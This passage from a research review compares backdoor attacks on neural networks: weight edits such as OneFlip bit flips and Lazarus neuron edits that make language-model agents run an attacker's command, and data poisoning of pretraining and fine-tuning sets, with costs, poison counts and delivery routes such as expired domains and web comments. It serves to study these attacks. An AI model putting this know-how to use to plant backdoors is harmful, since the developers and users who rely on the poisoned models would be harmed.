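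The table sits between the encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, and the rest of the model. It stores the vector that the trigger patch produces, the place where the patch must appear, and the vectors for a whole picture of the target class. When the patch appears there, the table swaps in the stored picture's vectors, and the rest of the model runs as if that picture were the input.

This works on more kinds of model than DFBA does. Guo and colleagues backdoored a vision transformer and two versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, with 100% attack success on three datasets. Clean accuracy didn't fall when the trigger was a grey square, but it fell by up to 2 points when the square was white, since some ordinary pictures have a white patch in the same corner. They also made BLIP, a captioning model, describe any picture containing the trigger as "a cat laying on a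 couch", and made a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produce cats.

The reported attack time is 0.00 hours, which would mean less than about 18 seconds. Poisoned fine-tuning of the vision transformer took 2.4 to 19.5 hours, depending on the dataset. Part of that gap reflects how much data the baseline trained on, as in the BadEdit comparison. Fine-tuning on ImageNet reached 98.7% attack success.

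This saving makes the backdoor harder to deliver. A victim who loads only the weights into their own copy of the standard architecture would leave out the table, so the attacker needs someone who will run the whole altered model. Guo and colleagues propose attracting such users by also putting useful entries in the table. These entries raised the vision transformer's accuracy on sketches from 41.7% to 50.3%. The backdoor can also only make the model treat one picture as another.

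### Doing without the weights

Some attackers can overwrite a model but can't study it first. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) consider a malicious script on an ordinary user's computer. Such a script can often read or write files but is much less likely to be able to run the whole model and compute gradients to find the best weights to change. Earlier attacks of this kind had to compute those gradients again for every new victim.

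The subnet replacement attack moves all the calculation to the attacker's own machine. The attacker trains a very narrow network, often only one channel wide, with the same number of layers as the victim's model. It learns to output roughly zero on ordinary pictures and a large number on pictures with the trigger. The attacker then swaps this network in for a path of the same shape in the victim's model, sets the connections between the path and the rest of the model to zero, and connects the path's output to the score for the target class.

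The calculation doesn't use the victim's weights, so the same replacement fits every model with that architecture, however its owner trained it. The attacker needs only the architecture and a few unlabelled pictures similar to those the victim's model handles. On CIFAR-10, replacing a one-channel path that made up less than 0.05% of VGG-16, another standard image network, gave 100% attack success and lowered clean accuracy by 0.02%. On ImageNet, attack success was over 99% and accuracy fell by less than 1%.

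The attacker uses the pictures to train the narrow network to recognise the trigger, so they can choose the trigger freely, which DFBA's attacker cannot do. Qi and colleagues showed that physical objects in front of a camera can work as triggers.

Against a published model, this method saves the attacker only some analysis. It helps more against a private model with a standard architecture, or against many differently trained copies at once. The attacker still needs write access. Qi and colleagues assume ordinary malware can provide it, but they demonstrated this only in their laboratory.

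### Changing the weights in memory

While a model is running, its weights sit in the computer's memory, so an attacker who can disturb that memory can change them without permission to change the file. The best-known way to do this is Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are so close together that accessing one row very frequently can disturb the charges in the next and flip some bits from 0 to 1 or the reverse.

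The first backdoor of this kind was TBT, by Rakin, He and Fan (2020). In a ResNet-18 stored at eight bits per weight, they needed to flip 84 of the 88 million bits. Flipping that many is hard with Rowhammer, because only some cells in a chip can flip and their positions are hard to predict. All 84 bits have to be stored in such cells. A pattern of memory access that flips one bit also often doesn't flip another.

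Researchers have therefore tried to reduce the number of bit flips an attack needs. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) report that TBT and two later attacks need around 100, and two others need around 10. Their own attack, OneFlip, needs one bit flip.

OneFlip exploits the way computers store full-precision numbers. The earlier attacks targeted quantized models, which store weights as small whole numbers, and there a single flip can change a weight only by a limited amount. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction, and its value is:

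v = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

Flipping a bit in the exponent multiplies or divides the number by a power of two. For example, one flip turns 0.75 into 1.5, while another turns it into about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which would wreck the model. Li, Meng and colleagues look for a weight in the last layer where one flip changes the value moderately and barely affects the model's results on ordinary pictures.

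OneFlip first picks which bit of a weight to flip, then computes a trigger that makes the neuron feeding that weight respond strongly. Most earlier attacks fixed the trigger first and searched for bits to suit it. In the paper's example, the trigger raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10. Multiplying that output by the altered weight of 1.5 adds 15 to the target class's score, which is enough to make the model choose that class.

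OneFlip averaged 99.6% attack success and a 0.06% drop in clean accuracy across four image datasets and several architectures, including a vision transformer. It did as well on these networks as any of the edits that rewrite a file.

The attack takes more than flipping one bit, though. For the calculations beforehand, the attacker still needs read access to the weights and a small set of ordinary pictures. They also have to run a program on the same physical machine as the victim's model, and that machine's memory must have a cell that can flip in the right place. Memory with error correction makes this harder, but Li, Meng and colleagues note that most consumer computers don't have it. As in DFBA, the trigger is a computed pattern rather than one the attacker picks for its meaning.

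The change is also usually temporary, because it affects the copy in memory and reloading the original file restores the original weight. Li, Meng and colleagues point out that a flip in the last stage of training, just before the developer saves the model, is an exception because the backdoor is then saved in the file.

### Using only the rounding

Quantization gives an attacker another opportunity, because whoever converts the model has to decide how to round its weights. Each weight is replaced with a multiple of some step size s. Ordinary rounding picks the nearest multiple, which changes the weight by at most s/2. Picking the nearest multiple on the other side of the weight changes it by more, but still by less than s.

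An attack called QuRA (2025) acts only through this choice. The attacker plants no data, trains nothing and adds no unusual values, since every weight in the result is one of the two multiples next to the original. One such change does almost nothing. But a neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and if rounding changes weight n by eₙ, the neuron's sum changes by:

Σ eₙxₙ

Ordinary rounding produces both positive and negative errors, which mostly cancel out. An attacker who chooses which way each weight is rounded can make the errors add up when the inputs xₙ come from the trigger and mostly cancel otherwise. Coarser quantization gives the attacker larger errors to work with, since the steps of a 4-bit format are 17 times as large as those of an 8-bit format over the same range of values.

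The attacker must control the conversion, and the victim must use the converted copy, but the attacker no longer needs to alter the original model or the place where it is stored. DFBA and subnet replacement can write any value into a neuron, whereas an attacker who can only round is limited in how far each weight can move and must build the backdoor from many small changes that the original weights allow.

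### A few neurons in a language-model agent

DFBA, subnet replacement and OneFlip all make an image classifier give one fixed label. An attacker might want much more from a language model that works as an agent, where surrounding software runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, tested such a backdoor on three recent open models: Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which have 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters. These are the largest targets of any weight edit described so far. In most of the tests, the trigger was meant to make the model write a short command that prints a harmless marker.

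Their attack, Lazarus, changes a few neurons in the last feed-forward block. If h is the vector that enters the block, each neuron adds the following to the model's running result:

silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d

Here g, u and d are the neuron's three weight vectors, and silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large and positive. So g largely determines when the neuron is active, and d determines which tokens it makes more likely. Lazarus looks for dormant neurons, which the attacker can switch off with almost no effect on the model's predictions. It assigns one neuron to each token of the command and rewrites that neuron's vectors so that it becomes active at the right moment after the trigger.

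A longer command therefore takes more neurons. Zeng and colleagues prove that one neuron per token is enough under certain conditions. To guarantee that ordinary behaviour stays nearly the same, they must also assume that the vectors following a trigger can be separated cleanly from all the others. A simple classifier could tell triggered from ordinary contexts with over 96% accuracy on all three models, which makes the assumption plausible but, as they note, doesn't establish it.

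The attacker needs to read the weights and get the altered model into use, but doesn't control the victim's software or instructions. The next table shows how much data the edit needed when the trigger was a word that occurs naturally in the agent's work. The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the edit shifted the model's predictions on ordinary inputs, with zero meaning no shift.

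| Model | Neurons edited | Examples for fitting | Attack success | Shift on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.018 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.003 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.002 |

The 23 examples, 7 with the trigger and 16 without, were enough only on the smaller model. Zeng and colleagues also used far more data than that. To choose the dormant neurons in Nemotron, they ran the model on 1,608 ordinary samples. They then fitted the edit with 18 settings and compared the results on roughly 1,200 further samples. An attacker could probably skip that comparison, because with the full data every setting produced a working backdoor, and the choice mainly affected how much the edit changed the model's behavior on ordinary inputs. The 1,608 ordinary samples are harder to skip,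 because they are used to identify which neurons are dormant. None of this data is hard to obtain, because the model generates it by working on public tasks.

The 1,608 samples contain about 2.5 million tokens that the model itself wrote. At two operations per parameter per token, running an 8-billion-parameter model over those tokens takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about seven minutes on a machine that sustains 10¹⁴ per second. The real figure is higher because the model also has to read the instructions and command outputs around those tokens, and the attacker has to generate the samples first. Fine-tuning the whole model once on the same text would take about three times as many operations as running it.

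Lazarus probably saves more memory than arithmetic. The edit is in the last block and doesn't change the vectors entering that block, so the attacker can compute those vectors once and store them. The fitting took 500 gradient steps, which adjusted only the edited neurons.

Those gradient steps make Lazarus similar to poisoned fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues describe the attack as working "without model training", and one version does set the weights by formula alone. But on Nemotron, with the same kind of trigger, that version shifted ordinary predictions by 2.8, compared with 0.002 after the gradient steps. The version with gradient steps trains seven neurons on examples that pair a trigger with the attacker's command, while poisoned fine-tuning trains the whole model on such examples. The experiments compare versions of the edit only with one another, so they don't show how much an attacker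 gains over ordinary fine-tuning by editing so few neurons.

Most of the success rates come from an easier test than real use. The researchers took recorded sessions, supplied the earlier tokens of the command, and checked whether the model predicted each next one. When Nemotron wrote freely for up to two responses, attack success was still about 99%. For one of the two kinds of trigger, the command also appeared in 0.14% of ordinary sessions without the trigger, or about three out of 2,169. Attack success on Qwen fell from 98% on the validation samples to 84% in the final evaluation, which included new tasks and an agent program absent from the fitting data.

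The command also has to be in the exact format the victim's software expects, and agent programs use different formats. Zeng and colleagues tried to cover several formats with one edit of 60 neurons in Qwen. The edited model produced the complete command in 75% of triggered cases for one program, 26% for another, and 40% for a third whose format wasn't in the fitting data. Nearly all the failures with the second program had the right command but the wrong punctuation around it. The attack is much easier if the attacker knows which software the victim uses.

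The two edited versions of Qwen kept most of the original's ability. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original solved 41 of 88 and each edited version solved 37. Each model attempted each task once, so the difference could be due to chance.

Concentrating the backdoor in so few neurons also makes it easier to find, because each neuron has to change a lot. A detector that uses only the weights, without the original model for comparison, detected 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. All the edited models were made with the same attack from the same three original models, so the detector might do worse on other edits.

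Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the core idea of the attack in February 2026, and the researchers then developed and tested it. This fits the evidence that language models can do the specialist's part of weight editing. Running such an editor may also be cheap. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit backdoors into open models of up to 3 billion parameters at an average cost of $1.74 a run, though a run does not necessarily produce a working backdoor.

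### What each attack needs

The table compares the five attacks that don't depend on converting the model. The evidence here for DFBA, subnet replacement and OneFlip comes only from image classifiers, which are far smaller than the models in the last row. Their speed and accuracy may not carry over to those models. DFBA, for instance, relies on a trigger that always occupies the same pixels, whereas a word can appear anywhere in a text. Cao and colleagues leave language models and transformers to future work.

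| Attack | Access | Data | Attacker's computing | Models tested | New restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBA (Cao and colleagues) | Reads the weights; needs write access or a victim who adopts the model | None | Under a second, without a graphics card | Image classifiers up to ResNet-101 (about 45 million weights) | The weights dictate the trigger's pattern |
| Lookup table (Guo and colleagues) | Reads the model; needs a victim who runs the altered version whole | One picture of the target class | Seconds | Vision transformer, CLIP, BLIP, Stable Diffusion | Adds a component; can only swap one picture for another |
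| Subnet replacement (Qi and colleagues) | Knows the architecture; needs write access | A few unlabelled pictures | Training a network under 0.05% of the size of VGG-16 | Image classifiers such as VGG-16 (about 138 million weights for ImageNet) | Must reach each victim's own copy |
| OneFlip (Li, Meng and colleagues) | Reads the weights; runs a program on the victim's machine | A small set of ordinary pictures | A search of the last layer and the calculation of a trigger | Image classifiers, including a vision transformer | Needs vulnerable memory; the flipped weight dictates the trigger |
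| Lazarus (Zeng and colleagues) | Reads the weights; needs write access or a victim who adopts the model | 23 to about 2,400 examples for fitting, with about 1,600 ordinary samples to choose the neurons | Running the model over the samples, then 500 gradient steps on a few neurons | Language models of 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters | Short, fixed commands in the format of the victim's software |

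## Poisoning experiments: how many examples, and who pays for the training

Every weight edit starts from a model that someone has already paid to train. An attacker who only plants data depends on someone else's later training run. The attacker has to prepare the poison before that run, knowing little about the model, so the amount needed matters a great deal. Until recently, researchers usually expressed that amount as a percentage of the training data.

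### From a percentage to a count

In most of the experiments in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens, and an attacker who needs 0.1% would have to supply 260 million of them.

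Zhang and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Their most effective poison, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, still clearly worked when it made up 0.001% of the training data, or about one million tokens. Because every model was trained on the same amount of data, the experiment couldn't show whether success depended on the poison's share of the data or on its absolute amount.

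Souly and colleagues separated the two. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

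The gibberish backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. In the successful runs, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, four times the increase the researchers count as a success. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no harder to poison.

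Souly and colleagues suggest that extra clean text might dilute the poison, but that a larger model may offset this by learning more from each example. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text partly test this explanation, because they varied the text fourfold while keeping the model the same size. The attack worked about equally well in all of them, so dilution seems to be weak even when the model doesn't grow.

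Souly and colleagues tried only three document counts, so the true minimum could lie anywhere between 100 and 250, and could vary with model size within that range. Documents also differ in length, and measured in tokens, their results agree quite well with those of Zhang and colleagues. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held about 420,000 tokens, and the 100 that failed held about 168,000. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect from one million tokens upwards, and the next lower amount they tried was 100,000.

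For the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an openly published model, from a saved version and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Each poisoned example was less effective when many shared a batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each weight update. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples.

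Both behaviours are simple. Gibberish could disrupt a service, but it gives an attacker no control over what the model does. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples.

### Tens of examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning let Souly and colleagues test a more dangerous behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, and the size of the dataset, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, made little difference. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all those that did not.

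That model also lost some general ability, but the poison doesn't seem to be the cause. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, while the score of a model fine-tuned without poison fell further, to 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the format of the questions, which required a letter as the answer, when the model had learned from its training data to answer in sentences.

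They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and also taught that model to switch from English to German. For language switching, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for more than 80% attack success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these results, in which S is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

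S = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

With no poison, the exponent is 1 and S is 2/n, which is almost zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, so S climbs towards 1. Solving for the number of examples gives:

β = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/S)] / ln(1/0.9)

Dataset size appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little influence. For 80% success, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required number of poisoned examples by only about 17%. The formula describes the trend better than the actual numbers. With its rounded constants, it predicts 32 and 37 poisoned examples for these two sizes, fewer than the experiments needed. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

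The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. In fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, lowering it to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. An attacker who runs the fine-tuning can choose the learning rate, but one who only supplies data has to plant enough poisoned examples for whatever rate the victim uses.

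A reviewer who reads the fine-tuning data might notice harmful answers. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, therefore tested poisoned examples that contained no harmful answers. They added a trigger word to harmful requests and gave "Sure" as the complete answer. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and tested them on harmful requests that the original models had refused.

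With about 50 poisoned examples, both models answered "Sure" to nearly every triggered request. They then produced harmful content in 60–80% of cases, although the fine-tuning data contained none. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave unsafe answers less than 15% of the time. Neither dataset size nor model size made much difference.

With more than about 50 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5-turbo almost always replied "Sure" and stopped. Tan and colleagues think its safety training had separated agreeing to a request from carrying it out. The attack was also much weaker when they removed harmful requests from the fine-tuning data. The models then needed about 150 poisoned examples to learn to say "Sure" reliably, and the smaller Llama model gave harmful content in about 20% of cases with the trigger, compared with 5% without it.

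The counts in both fine-tuning studies include only the poisoned examples. For each one, the researchers also added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so that the model would learn to misbehave only when the trigger was present. A developer's own safety data may already contain such refusals. If it doesn't, a contractor or annotator who wants a well-hidden backdoor may have to plant them too, which would double the number of examples.

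### Making an agent run a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a far more useful backdoor through pretraining data. It was meant to make a command-line agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so what the attack does can change long after training.

They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They then trained every model on clean data in three further stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains on example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The third, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, which they applied to command-line tasks whose results a program can check.

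The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations are invented chat transcripts in which a message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Declarations are documents, such as forum answers or notes on a software change, which state that the trigger calls for the command. The researchers also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker putting it there.

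The table shows attack success when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. An attack counts as a success if the agent writes the command at least once in 32 tries at the same request. The figures are averages over three runs, and the last column gives the lowest and highest final results among those runs.

| Poison and trigger | Parameters | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | Range after GRPO |
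|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, file path | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| Declarations, file path | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Declarations, file path | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Declarations, rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0–3.6% |
| Declarations, rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
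| Declarations, rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |
| Demonstrations, file path | 4 billion | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.4–5.9% |
| Demonstrations, rare string | 4 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0–0.1% |

DPO and GRPO removed little of the backdoor behavior present after SFT. Declarations worked much better than demonstrations, even though demonstrations look more like the situations where the agent will encounter the trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chats overwrite a learned way of replying but don't correct a false belief about what a file path requires.

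Counting a backdoor as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. In a single try, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. On the same tasks without the rare string, the models trained on declarations wrote the command in at most 0.06% of tries.

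A rate of 0.1% requires a lot of poison, about 500,000 declarations of roughly 200 tokens each. When Hu and colleagues used less, the attack almost stopped working. With the rare string as the trigger and the largest model, the success rate after GRPO was 20.0% in one run with the full amount, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% after every later stage in all five combinations of trigger and model size that they tried.

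Hu and colleagues' 250 documents were much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, so comparing document counts alone overstates the contrast. Their 2,500 documents, with about 500,000 tokens, are a closer match to the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues, but gave only 1.4% success in 32 tries. This comparison isn't entirely even either, because Souly and colleagues measured gibberish straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured the command after three more stages. Hu and colleagues also report no run combining 2,500 documents, the file-path trigger and the largest model, which might have done better.

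These smaller experiments don't show whether a constant count is enough for commands. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the final success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The middle model's rate was higher than in any of the three runs that gave a model of that size ten times as many poisoned documents, though those runs also used more clean text. Each of the smaller experiments was run only once, and the ranges in the table show how much identical runs can differ.

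### The victim's bill

The fine-tuning baselines in the weight-edit papers count the training as part of the poisoner's work. In pretraining poisoning, the victim does the training. Souly and colleagues' largest model took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, which is roughly 14,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics card) if each card sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That assumed speed is realistic, since Hu and colleagues pretrained their largest model in 4.5 days on 16 H200 cards, which works out at about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each card.

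The next table uses the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token and the same assumed speed for all four model sizes. In every row, the attacker supplies the same 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Victim's GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 30 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 330 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 4,100 |
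| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 14,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, the victim's training compute grows about 470-fold, while the attacker's work stays the same. The poisoned documents add only about 82 seconds on one GPU to the training of the largest model.

A short program can generate the gibberish for these documents, but the command backdoor costs more to prepare. Hu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial language model, to write its documents, which came to about 100 million tokens at the full rate. An attacker would have to pay for that text, but not for training the largest model, which took roughly 1,800 GPU-hours across pretraining and the three later stages.

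### Getting documents into the training data

In these pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An attacker has to post it publicly and hope that a developer collects it. Posting text on the web can be cheap, but most of it never reaches a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the poison is lost this way when an attacker posts it in comments on other people's web pages.

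They looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own text instead of posting anything. The tool that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of these comments. Only 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters that the developers of Dolma 3, an open training dataset, use to select well-formed English text of good quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the data is therefore:

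0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider that feasible with automated posting. Only about 6,300 of the 190,000 pages would have comments, so most attempts would fail at once, and finding suitable pages is a large part of the work.

In other ways the estimate is too favourable to the attacker. Some sites have protections against automated posting that don't show up in an archived page. The target of 250 comes from experiments with documents of about 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish, whereas the comments averaged under 40 words. Neither study tested whether 250 short comments would plant a backdoor, and Hu and colleagues' results with short documents suggest they might not.

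Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed the signal from gibberish poison, the kind that needs the fewest documents in the laboratory, but kept about two thirds of the false claims written in normal prose. Declarations are closer to normal prose, but Graf and colleagues didn't test them. Hu and colleagues added their declarations to a dataset after its makers had filtered it, so the declarations didn't go through that filtering.

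The 0.13% applies to one set of collection and filtering tools, and other developers may use different ones. The figure also depends heavily on where the attacker puts the text. Advertisements, for example, are on many pages but don't work for this, because Common Crawl stores a page before its advertisements load.

### Outlasting later training

Poison that gets into the training data also has to survive any clean training that follows. How well it survives varies widely with the behaviour it teaches and the amount of poison.

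| Study | Backdoor and amount of poison | Clean training afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, 0.1% of pretraining tokens | SFT and DPO | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answering harmful requests, 0.1% of pretraining tokens | SFT and DPO | No measurable loss of safety |
| Souly and colleagues | Answering harmful requests, poison at the start of fine-tuning | 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples | Close to 0% |
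| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German, planted in pretraining | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Close to 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command, about 500,000 documents, file-path trigger | SFT, DPO and GRPO | 92.7% in 32 tries (4 billion parameters) |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command, 250 documents, file-path trigger | SFT, DPO and GRPO | 0% in 32 tries (4 billion parameters) |

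The type of clean training matters as well as its length. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on ordinary text, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Training directly against the behaviour weakened it much faster. On GPT-3.5-turbo, training on 100 German questions with English answers cut attack success to below 30%. The researchers used this as a stand-in for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse the harmful requests that a backdoor would make it answer.

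This may explain why the command backdoor lasted and the harmful-answer backdoor of Zhang and colleagues did not. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it works directly against a backdoor that switches refusals off. Clean command-line tasks teach an agent to use its tools, but they are unlikely to include the particular file path, so they are unlikely to teach the agent not to run the attacker's script. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may also not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour properly. With the trigger present, the models often produced incoherent text.

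It isn't clear whether the effects of poisoning last better in larger models. Hu and colleagues' main experiments found that average success with declarations rose with each increase in size. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one of two competing companies, with no trigger. Poisoning 0.1% of tokens raised the share of comparisons in which the model favoured the chosen company by 18.6 percentage points for a model of 65 million parameters and by 19.0 for one of 1.3 billion. After SFT, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger.

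The two studies planted different behaviours, measured them differently and used different amounts of clean training afterwards, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Neither trained a model with more than 4 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion, but say they did not assess whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

### Attacking without a test run

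An attacker who edits weights can measure how well the attack works and discard failed edits before anyone else sees the file, but one who only plants data can't. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture, the rest of its training data, its chat format or the software around the agent. The attacker also can't choose when the poison appears in training. In the Llama fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, poison at the start of training was mostly ineffective, and poison spread throughout worked best.

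An attacker could test the attack on a smaller model first, but would have to pay to train it. By the calculation above, pretraining a 600-million-parameter model takes about 30 GPU-hours. If the number of poisoned examples needed really is nearly constant across model sizes, the attacker could learn a good deal from this test about a gibberish backdoor in a much larger model. They would learn less about the command backdoor, because its success rate changed greatly with model size. Even a test at the right size could mislead, since three runs with 1.7 billion parameters and the same settings ended with success rates ranging from 24% to 84%.

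An attacker can rehearse more easily when poisoning fine-tuning data than when poisoning pretraining data. A contractor who knows that a company is adapting an open model can download the same model and fine-tune it on a similar dataset, which takes a far shorter run than pretraining. The contractor would still have to guess the learning rate, which changed the number of examples needed from 20 to 90 in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments. An attacker who poisons pretraining data may not find out whether the attack worked until the developer releases the model, when it is too late to add more poison to that version's training.

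## Demonstrations and incidents outside the laboratory

In the experiments described above, the researchers mostly gave themselves the access that an attacker would have to obtain. A few went further and estimated what it would cost to control part of a real dataset, or put an altered model on a public site. Criminals have also attacked the software that AI developers install, and those attacks give some idea of how hard it is to get write access.

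### Buying part of a dataset

The makers of very large image datasets often publish only web addresses and captions, because the pictures themselves would take up too much space or raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put any picture at the listed address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the maker of the dataset and its later users see different pictures.

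"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. In 2022, some of the listed domains had expired and were for sale. For each dataset, buying enough of them to control at least 0.01% of the pictures would have cost no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million captioned pictures, 0.01% is about 40,000 pictures, or about a seventh of a cent per picture.

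The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in five of the datasets. The shares and downloads are lower limits, and the number of pictures is the share multiplied by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
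| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 | 7 |

An attacker can usually buy a larger share of an older dataset because more of its domains have expired, but new datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images. The same money also buys far more images in the large datasets. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for text, the largest datasets may be the cheapest to poison.

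Controlling a picture helps an attacker only if people still download it. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only when one IP address requested at least 90% of the pictures listed on those domains, which excludes most web crawlers. Over six months, they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned only error messages, so nobody received a poisoned picture.

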